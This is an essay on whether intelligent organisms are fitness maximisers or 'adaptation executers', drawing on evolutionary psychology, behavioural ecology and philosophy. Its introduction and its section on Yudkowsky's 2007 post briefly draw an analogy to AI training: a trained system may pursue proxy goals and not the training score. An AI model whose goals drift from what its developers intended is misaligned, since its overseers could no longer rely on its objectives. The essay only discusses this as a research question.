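# Whether more capable agents are fitness maximisers: general intelligence and evolved adaptation

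## Fitness, adaptations and the argument from intelligence

Evolutionary psychology treats the human mind, like the human body, as a product of natural selection. One of its central claims is that people and other animals act on appetites, fears and attachments that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than aiming at reproductive success itself, and that they go on doing so in places where this no longer helps. A common objection holds that this may be true of simple creatures but not of intelligent ones, because an intelligent agent can learn, solve problems that no ancestor faced and resist its appetites. On this view, selection should favour agents that pursue reproductive success itself. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, and researchers now ask whether such systems come to aim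 at the score.

### Natural selection and fitness

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they derive natural selection from the fact that organisms copy themselves and sometimes make errors. Most errors damage the offspring, but a few happen to make its design better at causing its own reproduction. Organisms with the better design leave more descendants, who inherit it, and over many generations it can replace every rival in the population. Chance also spreads some changes, but only selection systematically tends to accumulate useful ones, which is why biologists credit it with eyes and immune systems.

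The fitness of an organism, or of a heritable design, is its expected contribution to later generations, meaning the average over the ways things could have gone. An animal killed by lightning before it breeds leaves no offspring, but its design may still have high fitness.

A simple model shows the arithmetic. Suppose that offspring copy one parent, and that bearers of design A leave on average w_A surviving offspring each, against w_B for bearers of design B. If A makes up a fraction p of the population now, then in the next generation it makes up

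p′ = p·w_A / (p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B).

The ratio of A to B therefore grows by the factor w_A/w_B in every generation. With an advantage of 1 per cent, A rises from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000 in about 1,400 generations, or roughly 35,000 years at 25 years per generation. Sexual reproduction complicates the details, but the formula contains only counts of offspring and has no term for whether any organism wants them.

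A design can also spread through its bearer's relatives, since they are more likely than average to carry the same design. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1964. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A disposition to help relatives spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and relative, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper gives up. Giving up one child so that a full sister can raise three more meets this condition, because half of three is more than one.

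### The taste for sugar

An adaptation is a heritable feature that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides list the conditions a feature must meet, which the human taste for sugar illustrates. The feature has to develop reliably across the species, as the taste for sugar does. It has to match a recurring fact about the world, in this case that sweet foods such as ripe fruit contained energy and that energy was scarce. And it has to have become standard because of that match. People who liked sweetness sought out fruit, went hungry less often and left more children, who also liked sweetness.

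Many features fail the test. Bones are white because calcium salts are white, but selection favoured calcium for its hardness, so the colour is a by-product. A liking for ice cream is probably a by-product too, since our ancestors had no ice cream and the liking comes from older tastes for sugar and fat.

The recurring conditions that selected an adaptation make up its ancestral environment, which is closer to a statistical average over many generations than to a particular place such as the African savannah. For much of human psychology, evolutionary psychologists look to the Pleistocene, the period from roughly 1.8 million to 10,000 years ago, when people lived in small bands and hunted and gathered their food. In the model above, a design with a 1 per cent advantage that stood at 1 in 1,000 when farming began, about 10,000 years ago, would have reached only about 5 per cent of the population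 by now. Larger advantages spread faster, as the ability of many adults to digest milk did in the farming era, so "too recent for evolution" is only a rule of thumb. It is safe to apply to cheap refined sugar, which has been around for only a few generations.

The taste for sugar gives its bearer a proxy goal, which is something an agent values for its own sake and that correlated with fitness in the past. A child who reaches for a peach wants the sweetness itself, not as a means to calories, let alone grandchildren. Sweet foods provided calories, and calories led to descendants, often enough that the desire for sweetness could evolve without the child's mind representing either link.

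A proxy goal persists even where pursuing it no longer raises fitness. Evolutionary psychologists therefore distinguish between being an adaptation, which depends on a feature's history, and being adaptive, which depends on whether the feature raises fitness now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists ways people fail to behave adaptively, such as using contraceptives, eating unhealthy amounts of fatty food and passing up the chance to donate sperm or eggs. These examples are consistent with the claim that the mind consists largely of adaptations, but they count against the idea that those adaptations promote fitness in every environment.

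### Adaptation executers

In an often-quoted sentence, Tooby and Cosmides conclude that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer is an agent whose behaviour comes from its adaptations, whether or not they raise fitness in its present surroundings. The argument for this thesis is causal. Selection acts over generations and leaves behind mechanisms, which interact with the organism's environment to produce its behaviour. Selection does not adjust what a particular animal does in a particular situation, so if the animal's behaviour matches what would raise its present fitness, that match has to come through the mechanisms.

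Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness maximisers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what salt-preference mechanisms humans have, if any, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene. The two approaches can agree about an ancestor who rarely found salt, but they differ over Susan, who has a full shaker on the table and may not be increasing her fitness by using it.

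The thesis is compatible with organisms having goals. Some evolved mechanisms probably work by representing a state of the world and steering towards it, and Tooby and Cosmides suggest "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as goals of this sort. They deny that any mechanism has "maximize your fitness" as its represented goal, and add that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This second claim is much stronger, and the thesis does not depend on it. If selection happened to equip organisms with more immediate goals, they are adaptation executers whether or not another design was possible.

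Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that people readily see animals as pursuing fitness because they confuse two kinds of feedback. In evolution, designs that reproduce well become more common, which from a distance resembles the pursuit of a goal. Animals also contain feedback, and some of it really is goal-seeking, so people conclude that evolution's apparent goal must be the animal's goal. But the evolutionary feedback that shaped an organism acted on past generations. Its genes are fixed at conception, and present selection can shape only the designs of its descendants. If its behaviour still suits the present, that is because the present still resembles the past in the respects that matter to the mechanism behind that behaviour.

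Tooby and Cosmides name the evolutionists Richard Alexander and Paul Turke as holding somewhat contrary views. Part of the disagreement is about what "maximise" means.

### From evolutionary psychology to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, brought the thesis to a very different readership in a blog post of 11 November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) opens with the sentence about adaptation executers and explains it through taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds directed people to sugar and fat, the scarcest and most critical foods. Calories are now abundant in rich countries and often harmful, but taste buds have not changed. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything an ancestor could have eaten, and people find it delicious.

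Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's purpose is in its designer's mind, not in the steel, so a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Taste buds did not even have a designer, only a long history in which people who liked sugar ate fruit and had children. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause of a taste bud (that history) from its physical form (a molecular sensor wired to reinforcement circuits) and its present consequences, which may include getting fat and having fewer children.

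Some of this is overstated. Yudkowsky writes that nobody who deliberately aimed at genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless starving, but one cookie makes next to no difference to how many descendants someone has, and refusing it might offend a useful friend. The post also gives no data to show that overeating leads to fewer children. *Adaptation Executors*, a reference page by Yudkowsky and Grognor on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, contains a better test. If taste buds tracked fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients should start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, and we can observe this from their tastes alone, without data on how many children they have.

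The 2007 post is now on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Later posts there have continued to link to it, including *Reward is not the optimization target*, from July 2022, and *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, from October 2023. Its appeal is the comparison with AI training. If selection for reproduction produced creatures that want sweetness, then training an AI system on some measure of success need not produce a system that wants success by that measure. How far the comparison holds depends on how training works, and critics disputed the biological premise from the start.

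### The argument from intelligence

One of those critics left a short comment under Yudkowsky's post. People may be machines made of meat, the comment runs, but they are adaptive machines, and intelligence lets them do more than carry out the adaptations they already have. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Intelligence produces new responses within a single lifetime. Most higher animals can learn, and many can solve at least simple problems.
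2. Intelligent agents can resist their evolved drives.
3. So intelligent agents are more than adaptation executers.
4. Something that actively maximises its fitness has, "by definition", higher fitness than something that does not. So there is significant selective pressure towards being a fitness maximiser.

The comment does not argue that this pressure has made intelligent agents into fitness maximisers, or is on the way to doing so, and it would need that step to overturn Tooby and Cosmides's thesis.

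The comment describes intelligence as generating new adaptations "on the fly". Nobody can do that in the biological sense, since an adaptation is heritable and takes generations to spread, but the point still holds if we speak of new responses instead. Take a woman with a family history of diabetes who picks up a packet of biscuits, works out the sugar in a serving from the label, and puts the packet back. She wanted the biscuits for their taste, but overruled that desire using a label, something her Pleistocene ancestors never read. It seems perverse to describe her as carrying out a Pleistocene programme for finding fruit.

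The claim about selection is appealing in its own right. In a town full of cheap sweets, one person might eat whatever tastes good, while another weighs every choice by its likely effect on her number of descendants and is intelligent enough to estimate that effect roughly correctly. The second person seems bound to have more descendants, and if her way of choosing is heritable, it should spread.

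The argument depends heavily on this last claim, about selection, because it is the only one that points to fitness in particular. An agent could be much more than an adaptation executer and still aim at something else, such as holiness or a complete stamp collection. The woman in the biscuit example acts against a craving, but the example does not by itself show what she is aiming for.

Evolutionary psychologists reply that the ability to learn is itself an adaptation and works towards evolved standards, so what counts as a good result for the learner still depends on things such as sweetness, pain and the regard of other people.

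Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, take this line when they deny that learning and culture are rival explanations to evolved programs. On their account, learning is one of the things those programs do, so a description of the programs has to explain it. The 1990 paper had already extended the point to planning, arguing that even a mechanism for dealing with novel situations has to sort them into categories shaped by past selection. Both papers state a position more than they prove it, and the evidence that learning works this way is a separate matter.

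Even if the reply is right about where learning comes from, three questions remain in dispute, because an evolved ability can still lead its owner to do new things. Does flexible behaviour free an agent from its evolved motives, or only give it new ways of serving them? If an agent does gain some freedom, does that freedom lead it towards fitness? And does selection in fact push intelligent agents to make fitness their goal?

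## Three meanings of "fitness maximiser"

People who disagree about whether organisms are fitness maximisers often mean different things by the term. It can have three meanings, and an organism may be a fitness maximiser in one sense but not in the others.

- An *actual fitness maximiser* achieves the highest fitness open to it in its present surroundings.
- An *as-if fitness maximiser* behaves as an agent aiming at fitness would behave with the same options and information, whatever goes on inside it.
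- An *explicit fitness maximiser* represents fitness as its goal and chooses actions by their expected effect on it.

The argument from intelligence uses these meanings interchangeably. According to the argument, whatever actively maximises its fitness has higher fitness "by definition". That is true of an actual maximiser, because the term means having the highest available fitness, but it is not true of an explicit one. A man who wants descendants more than anything may have none because he spends his fertile years and his savings on a worthless treatment, while a neighbour who never thinks about descendants but likes sex and babies may have six children. Explicit maximisers may still do better on average, but that would have to be shown with evidence rather than by definition.

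### What would count as evidence

To show that an organism is an actual fitness maximiser, a researcher would have to compare its behaviour with the alternatives open to it and find that none has higher expected fitness. Listing the alternatives is the hard part, and Tooby and Cosmides complain in their 1990 paper that researchers who call a behaviour adaptive rarely specify what they are comparing it with. Counting people's total offspring doesn't remove the need for this comparison. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people were clearly doing something that raised reproduction. But better food production and medicine could account for all of that growth, even if most other behaviour did nothing for fitness or reduced it.

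Testing the as-if claim requires a model that specifies in advance what the organism can do and detect. The researcher uses it to work out which behaviour would be best for fitness, then checks whether the organism's behaviour changes with conditions as the model predicts. Systematic departures from the predictions count against the claim. The test does not depend on what the organism thinks or wants.

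The explicit claim is about mechanism. A good test breaks the link between fitness and something that usually accompanies it, and lets the agent learn that the link is broken. Someone who valued sex only as a means to descendants would lose interest in it on learning that it could not produce any. If the agent carries on as before, that counts against the claim. So does the absence of any state in its brain or program that represents fitness. If the agent never learns that the link is broken, the test shows little, because an explicit maximiser with outdated information would make the same mistake.

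### Deep Blue and expected fitness

An exchange in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2007 post depended on these differences. One commenter compared organisms to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Calling organisms adaptation executers rather than fitness maximisers, the commenter wrote, is like calling Deep Blue an instruction executer rather than a maximiser of expected position value. Deep Blue is both, because it maximises by executing instructions. The commenter argued that Tooby and Cosmides had confused "why" explanations with "how" explanations and had attacked a position that nobody held, since no biologist thinks that organisms always achieve the highest fitness. In the commenter's view, organisms maximise their *expected* fitness, and their expectations may be wrong in an unfamiliar environment.

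Another commenter replied that Deep Blue calculates how good its position is and chooses moves accordingly, whereas organisms do not calculate their fitness but think about food, survival and mates, which usually lead to reproduction in a natural environment. The first commenter answered that, in a behaviourist sense, an organism is a fitness maximiser if it responds to its inputs roughly as a maximiser of expected fitness would.

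This answer replaces the explicit reading with the as-if reading, which drew a different objection. A third commenter pointed out that anyone can "explain" any action as maximising utility by defining utility carefully enough. If organisms with mistaken expectations still count as maximising expected fitness, then so does someone who commits suicide before having children, and the theory predicts nothing. The first commenter denied this and attributed such cases to brain damage, disease, misconceptions and other malfunctions.

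The objection is a good one, but there is a way to meet it. Suppose that an organism notices a cue c, such as a smell, and can respond in various ways. An as-if maximiser takes the action a that gives the highest value of

Σₛ P(s | c) · w(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, P(s | c) is the probability of each state given the cue, and w(a, s) is the fitness that results from taking action a in that state. The formula leaves open where the probabilities come from. If a biologist may choose them after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour will come out as the best one. If they have to be the frequencies that held in the ancestral environment, the claim becomes testable, and it predicts particular mistakes wherever those frequencies have changed.

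But with the probabilities fixed in this way, the as-if claim hardly conflicts with Tooby and Cosmides's thesis, because an organism that responds to cues in the way that was best for its ancestors is an adaptation executer. The first commenter was right that the two descriptions are compatible, though only on this reading.

### The case against fitness-striving

The charge that nobody held the position under attack is weaker, because Tooby and Cosmides quote two researchers who seem to have held it. The biologist Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that people can read their social environment, determine "with reasonable certainty" which strategy will maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of behaviour within a species comes from a single underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity.

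Tooby and Cosmides object that this picture of organisms as fitness-strivers confuses the process of selection with the psychology that selection produces. The confusion affects what researchers look for, because someone who thinks of people as fitness-strivers will take a match between behaviour and present fitness as an explanation of the behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides think the match itself needs explaining, as the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic did before geologists had a theory of moving plates.

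Tooby and Cosmides use Israeli kibbutzim as their main example. Unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to an evolved mechanism that dampens sexual interest in people we lived closely with as small children. Among our ancestors, those people were usually siblings, and avoiding them reduced the risk of having children with inherited disorders. In a kibbutz, the same mechanism turns people away from suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that people strive to maximise fitness would look for some present benefit in avoiding childhood playmates, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive, and with enough ingenuity could always find one.

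The 1990 paper also makes the more ambitious argument that the idea of an all-purpose fitness maximiser is incoherent. Every decision rule relies on cues, but a cue that predicts one outcome in one environment can predict the opposite outcome in another. Across all possible environments, therefore, no cue carries any information, and a rule meant to work in all of them could only choose at random.

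The argument from cues rules out an actual maximiser that succeeds everywhere, but an explicit maximiser does not have to succeed everywhere. A doctor can aim at her patients' health without a treatment that works in every possible world. She needs some reliable starting assumptions and a way of learning what works where she practises. The argument does not settle whether evolution could supply the equivalent for fitness.

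Tooby and Cosmides accept talk of maximisation as a thought experiment or an aid to modelling, provided that researchers remember it is a metaphor. Their position is therefore closer to their opponents' than their tone suggests.

### Organisms as maximising agents

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings, rely heavily on this metaphor. Grafen writes in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008) that empirical biologists in many fields have routinely assumed since the 1970s that selection leads organisms to act as if they were more or less maximising fitness.

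A good example is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Suppose that a bird is picking berries from a bush. Berries get harder to find the longer it stays, but the next bush is some distance away. If the bird gathers g(t) berries in t minutes and needs T minutes to reach the next bush, its overall rate of intake is

g(t) / (t + T).

This rate is highest if the bird leaves when its current rate of gain, g′(t), has fallen to the overall average. If g(t) is proportional to √t, for example, the best stay is exactly as long as the journey. A bird whose bushes are nine minutes apart should therefore stay longer in each than one whose bushes are four minutes apart, and an observer can check this by timing the visits. The model assumes that faster feeding led to more offspring, but not that the bird cares about offspring or can do calculus.

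The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends this way of working. A biologist who says that a trait has an optimum must have in mind an agent with a goal, because the optimum is whatever best serves that goal. Biologists use the optimum to generate predictions, particularly about why individuals or species differ. They can do this without believing that the trait is at its optimum, and Gardner holds that no trait ever exactly is. Ecologists similarly let rabbit populations take fractional values in their models without believing that fractional rabbits exist.

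It is less obvious why the goal should be fitness. Alan Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), tries to derive this from population genetics, which describes how gene frequencies change and has no agents in it. Optimisation theory, by contrast, describes an agent choosing the best of several options. Grafen wants to prove that when gene frequencies reach equilibrium, each individual does what an agent maximising some quantity would do.

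Such a proof would also identify the quantity being maximised, which need not be the number of offspring. One offspring born when the population is ten makes up 10 per cent of the species' reproductive value, or long-run contribution to the gene pool, whereas a thousand born when it is a million make up only 0.1 per cent. In the models Grafen analyses, where good and bad years affect everyone, individuals at equilibrium maximise their expected share of this value. Grafen also argues that biologists can hardly avoid words like "selfish" and "altruism", and that tying these words to an explicit model protects against anthropomorphism better than trying to avoid them.

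Population geneticists have often doubted that selection maximises anything. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, objects that when the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is, selection typically does not maximise average fitness, and probably does not maximise anything closely related to it either. Trees in a wood show how selection can lower average fitness. Each tree gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, so selection favours height, and all the trees end up putting into their trunks resources that could have gone into seeds. But Grafen's claim is about individuals, and each tree may still be doing the best it can given the height of the others.

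A harder case for Grafen is sickle-cell anaemia, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies become seriously ill. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two 0.2. Selection then keeps the variant at one-ninth of all copies of the gene, and at this equilibrium only about 20 per cent of newborns have the fittest combination. A later mutation might remove the problem, but that possibility gives no reason to expect individuals to maximise fitness in the meantime.

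Birch concludes that looking for a universal principle may be a mistake, and that biologists might do better to find conditions under which selection maximises fitness and show that these held when a particular trait evolved. Grafen, in *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, is more optimistic about assuming fitness maximisation, but accepts that further work may uncover substantive exceptions.

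The philosopher Samir Okasha also looks for conditions in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). As Robert A. Wilson explains in a review, Okasha distinguishes between treating an organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one. Treating an organism as an agent may be legitimate even for a cactus, whose spines we can think of as its strategy for keeping herbivores away, but treating selection as an agent often leads to confusion. Okasha finds no general theoretical proof that selection maximises fitness, so he thinks the case for seeing traits as well adapted has to rest on evidence.

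He treats an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's own fitness. Male sterility in some flowering plants violates this condition. Mitochondrial genes usually pass to the next generation through seeds and not through pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. The plant's other genes lose a route into the next generation, so male sterility makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

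Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. If the condition requires complete unity, hardly any organism will meet it, and if it allows some conflict, we can no longer use it to decide when to stop treating the organism as an agent. This objection seems right, but the condition is still useful as a warning, because the more an organism's genes conflict, the less a single goal will explain.

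Neither Grafen's proofs nor Okasha's condition bears on whether any animal has fitness in mind. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed offspring. Biologists may say that the mother knows the pups won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This can help explain why the behaviour evolved, but Okasha treats whether animals really have such beliefs and desires as a separate question.

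### A tick, a chess program and a would-be ancestor

Three cases show how the meanings combine: a tick, a chess program, and a woman who knows evolutionary theory and wants as many descendants as possible. In 1934 the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described a female tick waiting on a twig. She drops when she smells butyric acid, which mammals give off from their skin. If she lands on something warm, she finds a bare patch, fills up with blood, lays her eggs and dies. (Ticks more often grab a passing animal than drop on it, but the example works either way.)

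| | Actual fitness maximiser? | As-if fitness maximiser? | Explicit fitness maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick | Perhaps, where the smell still means a mammal | Roughly, judged by ancestral conditions | No |
| Chess program | At best while people copy the strongest programs | Only while people copy the strongest programs | No, but it explicitly maximises position value |
| Woman who wants descendants | Only if her beliefs are accurate enough | Yes, judged by her own beliefs | Yes, or very nearly |

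The tick's behaviour fits the earlier formula. Suppose that in the ancestral environment the smell came from a mammal 90 times in 100, a meal led to 50 surviving offspring, and a wasted drop meant 5 fewer. Dropping then led to an average of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 5 = 44.5 more surviving offspring than staying put. In a laboratory where the butyric acid comes from a bottle and there are no mammals, dropping means 5 fewer offspring, but the tick still drops. She is no longer an actual maximiser, and she counts as an as-if maximiser only if we judge her by the old probabilities.

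Okasha discusses a similar case, first raised by the philosopher Larry Wright, in which the animal's behaviour does have a goal of sorts. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to changing light. The movement probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators or brings some other benefit that varies with light levels. An experimenter can use a lamp to change the light so that it no longer matches the benefit, and the plankton still follow the light.

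A chess program has fitness only in the sense that people copy it. If people copy the programs that win most, a strong program behaves as if it aimed to be popular, but it calculates only the value of positions, using factors such as the remaining pieces and the king's safety. If customers come to prefer opponents that let them win, the program will keep beating them and people will stop copying it. The comparison with Deep Blue therefore supports Tooby and Cosmides's view better than that of the commenter who proposed it, because a system can calculate, look ahead and explicitly maximise something without representing its own fitness.

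The woman does represent something close to fitness, though a strict maximiser of inclusive fitness would also value two extra nieces as much as one extra child. Her behaviour can still go wrong, as the tick's does when it drops for nothing. If the water in a new town lowers her fertility and she doesn't know it, she may keep drinking it and have fewer children than she could have had. Unlike the tick, she stops when someone tells her about the problem, even if the water tastes better than anything else in town, because she wants descendants.

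## Whether flexible behaviour escapes evolved motives

According to the argument from intelligence, the fact that people can resist their drives shows that they are more than adaptation executers. Whether this follows depends on whether they can change their ends or only their means. An agent's ends are the things it wants for their own sake, and its means are what it does to get them. A man who wants to see his mother can take the train, borrow a car or walk, and if he is clever he may find a route that nobody has used before, but these are all changes of means. His end changes only if he stops wanting to see her or starts wanting something else for its own sake.

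Much of what people call intelligence is flexibility in how an agent pursues its goals. A very flexible agent could still want only what its ancestors wanted. Its intelligence would then make it better at serving evolved motives without freeing it from them.

### What an agent can change

A tick drops when it smells butyric acid, and it cannot learn to ignore the smell. Other animals have conditional responses, which vary with circumstances according to a fixed rule. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, which makes the mother fertile again sooner. As Cosmides and Tooby explain in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, a male's first mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups several days before any of his own could be born. Zebras keep grazing near a lion if they can tell that it has eaten recently.

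In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranges minds in a tower according to how they generate and test possible actions. Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor, and only natural selection can improve their behavioural rules. The idea goes back to Dennett's *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), which argued that a theory of intelligence must not assume intelligence, for instance by imagining a clever little man controlling the brain. Natural selection already explains good design without a designer, so Dennett looks for similar processes of trial and selection inside the animal.

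Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learn by trial and error, so how they respond to a situation can change within their lifetimes. For example, when a hungry rat presses a lever by accident and food appears, it starts pressing the lever more often. But the rat did not learn to treat food as a good result, and it could not have learned to press the lever without already treating some results as better than others.

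In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) adds a simpler kind of learner, the Humean creature. It learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Such an animal could learn something useful even if it could not tell good outcomes from bad. But if it pressed a lever and got food, it would have no reason to press the lever again, because it could learn only to expect food when the lever went down.

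Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in imagination before taking them. Cosmides and Tooby describe an early human hunting a monkey in a tree. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape along a branch into the next tree, and if he comes across from the next tree, it will escape down the trunk. He foresees both failures, so he thinks of breaking the branch before he climbs. A Popperian creature can therefore change its whole plan, including steps it has never taken or enjoyed.

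The hunter still has to judge which imagined outcome is better. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, suggests that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by the feelings each one immediately arouses, as if some options smelled bad. If so, these creatures judge imagined outcomes by much the same likes and dislikes as real ones, and planning by itself does not change their ends.

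Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles and fish as Popperian because they use information to filter their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith thinks this standard is too weak, since even Pavlov's dogs would meet it. His stricter standard requires an animal to work out the consequences of an action without performing it, which people can do and perhaps some mammals and birds can too. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues on a related ability, working out how to produce an effect after only watching it happen. They gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box whose workings hinted at a shortcut to the reward. The children found the shortcut, while the crows only repeated actions that had already been rewarded. But even if Dennett is right about fish, his evidence shows only that they choose their means well, not that they can form new ends.

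Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are at the top. They use tools that others have made. A child with scissors, for example, can cut paper neatly without having to invent them. Words are also tools, and Dennett argues that they improve both the options people think of and the tests people apply to those options. Someone with language can ask whether an action is legal or would please God, tests that an animal without language could hardly apply. Such tests can give people new ends from outside, though they do not have to. A person might obey God only for fear of hell, and the fear of pain is one of the oldest motives.

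Dennett calls his four creatures caricatures. Godfrey-Smith doubts that they form a tower above the Skinnerian level, because learning from others is more widespread than planning in imagination and does not seem to depend on it. The order still ranks how much an agent can change, but for these reasons it is not a history of the mind. The tower has no separate level for revising one's own ends, the furthest kind of flexibility, although language makes such revision much easier.

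### Arbitrary goals as a by-product

Plans need intermediate goals, and almost anything can serve as one. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of Zorro, the masked swordsman of adventure stories, who plays the fool to hide his identity. Looking foolish brings no reward in itself, but he makes it his goal because it helps him defeat his enemies. San hunters in southern Africa collect the larvae of a local beetle to poison their arrows, though people are very unlikely to have an evolved desire for beetle larvae.

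Cosmides and Tooby call this ability improvisational intelligence, meaning the use of new, local or passing facts to reach adaptive outcomes. They argue that a mind that can work out how to reach any useful intermediate goal can also work out how to reach useless ones. The skills a hunter uses to find larvae would serve equally well for someone who wanted to own one beetle of every species. People became able to pursue useless goals as a side effect of improvisation, without selection having to favour such pursuits. Cosmides and Tooby therefore treat keeping improvisation "coupled to adaptive goals" as one of two obstacles to its evolution. The other was drawing correct or useful conclusions often enough to make the thinking worthwhile.

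This point supports the argument from intelligence, though it comes from the founders of the view that the argument is meant to refute. But being able to work out how to reach a goal is different from wanting it. Zorro could plan his own bankruptcy as skilfully as he plans his disguise, but he has no wish to. An agent normally wants an intermediate goal because of the end it serves, so it should drop that goal on learning that it no longer helps, just as the hunters would leave the larvae alone if the poison stopped working.

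To escape evolved motives through improvisation, an agent would need an intermediate goal that outlives its purpose, and people do seem to have some. A man may begin to save because he is afraid of poverty, and go on counting every penny after he has become rich and knows that he is safe. What started as a means seems to have become an end. (Or he may still be afraid, whatever he knows, in which case he has not escaped at all.)

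An animal's drive can respond to the wrong object and do nothing for its fitness, even though the animal has acquired no new end. A male robin will attack a tuft of red feathers as if it were a rival, and a man may look for pornographic pictures when he could be courting women. Cosmides and Tooby attribute both behaviours to evolved mechanisms that respond to more things than the ones they evolved for.

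### The case for rebellion

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known statement of the view that people can escape their evolved motives. His 1976 book *The Selfish Gene* treats bodies as vehicles for genes, but its chapter on culture ends with the line "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." His reason is that people have foresight. Selection favours whatever reproduces best now, even if it leads to disaster later, but a person can imagine the disaster and give up an immediate advantage to avoid it. In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins adds that we already rebel in a small way whenever we use contraception.

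Dennett reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way to get there is to be frozen. You build a giant robot to carry your capsule and protect it for four centuries. You can't foresee what the robot will face, so you let it form its own subsidiary goals for keeping you alive. It may have to bargain with robots that protect other sleepers. Over the centuries its goals may drift, and another robot may even persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause. All its later preferences descend from the ones you gave it, but some may now be bad for you.

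Dennett then compares people to the robot. In his view, our genes are the original source of everything that matters to us, but we can use experience and culture to build almost entirely independent concerns on that base. He devised the story for a debate about whether a machine's states can have meanings of their own, so he does not try to show how often human goals drift this way. The story does show that a goal's origin does not strictly limit what it can become.

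The psychologist Keith Stanovich builds on both authors in his 2004 book *The Robot's Rebellion*. He compares genes to engineers who have sent a vehicle to Mars. Radio signals take minutes to arrive, so the engineers cannot steer the vehicle around every rock and have to give it general goals and some ability to choose for itself. Genes have even less control, because they help to build a brain but cannot respond to what its owner meets next week. Stanovich describes reflexes and other quick, automatic responses as on a short leash, because they tie a particular action to a particular trigger. General goals, such as staying safe or gaining status, are on a long leash because they don't specify how to achieve them.

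The less directly genes control behaviour, the more room there is for a person's goals to diverge from whatever would spread their genes. Stanovich thinks that the two coincide most of the time. People want to stay alive, for instance, and staying alive has usually helped them to reproduce. When the two conflict, he expects automatic responses to favour spreading genes against the person's interests more often than considered judgements do, and he recommends putting the person's goals first. For example, a man might feel a sudden urge to sleep with his boss's wife. Acting on such urges may have left his ancestors with more children on average, but he could lose his job and his marriage, and he can consider those risks and decide not to act.

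The man restrains himself to protect his income, standing and marriage, and people very probably have evolved motives for wanting these. The conflict Stanovich describes between a person and their genes can therefore be a conflict between two of the person's evolved motives, one of which does less for fitness.

The comparison with Dennett's robot is also weaker than it looks. You gave the robot the explicit goal of preserving you, so if it abandons you, it has changed its highest goal. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, human beings never had the goal of spreading their genes, only motives such as hunger, lust and affection for children. A person can therefore limit the spread of his genes without giving up any goal he ever had, and often without resisting any of his motives.

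### Four people who seem to resist

Defenders of the adaptation-executer view reply that when people resist one drive, it is usually because another evolved motive is stronger. This is plausible, but there are so many evolved motives that someone can always find one to fit, whether a person eats a slice of cake or refuses it. To make the reply testable, we have to name the motive beforehand and ask what the person would do on learning that the behaviour no longer served it.

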